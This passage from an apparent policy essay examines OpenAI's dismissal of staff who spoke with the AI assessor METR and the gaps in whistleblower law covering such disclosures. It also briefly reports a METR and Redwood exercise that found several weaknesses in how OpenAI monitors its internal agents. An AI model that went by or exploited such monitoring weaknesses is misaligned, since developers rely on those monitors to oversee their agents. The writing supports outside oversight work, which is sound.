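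OpenAI fired METR's official contact, who says he never received a written explanation. Employees who know this may be afraid to talk to an assessor, although the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for being candid with METR. Clear rules would reduce this fear even if the dismissals were entirely justified, because staff would know what they could safely say.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff have become less open. Korbak and colleagues say that staff they used to work with are afraid to speak, but they are a party to the dispute and nobody has published a survey. METR could count how often OpenAI's staff volunteered information before and after the dismissals, without naming anyone.

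OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, which include embedding outside assessors and setting clear rules for working with them. On October 22, three weeks after news of the firings, METR published the results of another project at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI evidently didn't cut METR off completely, although the testing may have taken place before the firings.

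The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent their letter a week later. They asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information, and to answer by November 13.

### Whether the law protects staff who talk to assessors

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks existing law would probably not protect the three researchers as whistleblowers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that California protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. METR is a private third party, so an employee who told it about a dangerous model could have less protection than one who told the state's attorney general. It's unclear whether telling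 an evaluator who works inside the company, with access like an employee's, would count as an internal report.

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A general right to tell them anything would let employees decide who could be trusted with a developer's secrets, and an outside group may have poor security or friends at a rival. This objection is much weaker when employees are talking to an assessor that the developer has already given access and bound to secrecy.

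Even a report to the government may not be protected. California's SB 53 covers warnings about AI dangers only if the risk is catastrophic, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw that a test could let agents break into one company might struggle to show that the danger was large enough. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible. Most other states protect only people who report a violation of the law, and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

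Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly the same protections and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard because an employee would not have to wait for a catastrophe or find a broken law. But the standard would not settle whether an employee can safely take the same concern to a private assessor. The Senate draft that would let the government block models would also override state AI laws, so it could weaken the existing protection unless Congress replaced that protection.

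Without waiting for Congress, OpenAI or Anthropic could promise in its contract with METR not to punish staff for what they tell METR in good faith about the subjects under assessment. The promise could exclude deliberate lies and secrets unrelated to safety, much as the FAA's leniency excludes deliberate violations. The developer should also put the promise in employment contracts so that staff can enforce it themselves. Otherwise METR would have to decide whether to sue a developer over a fired employee while relying on that developer for access to its next model.
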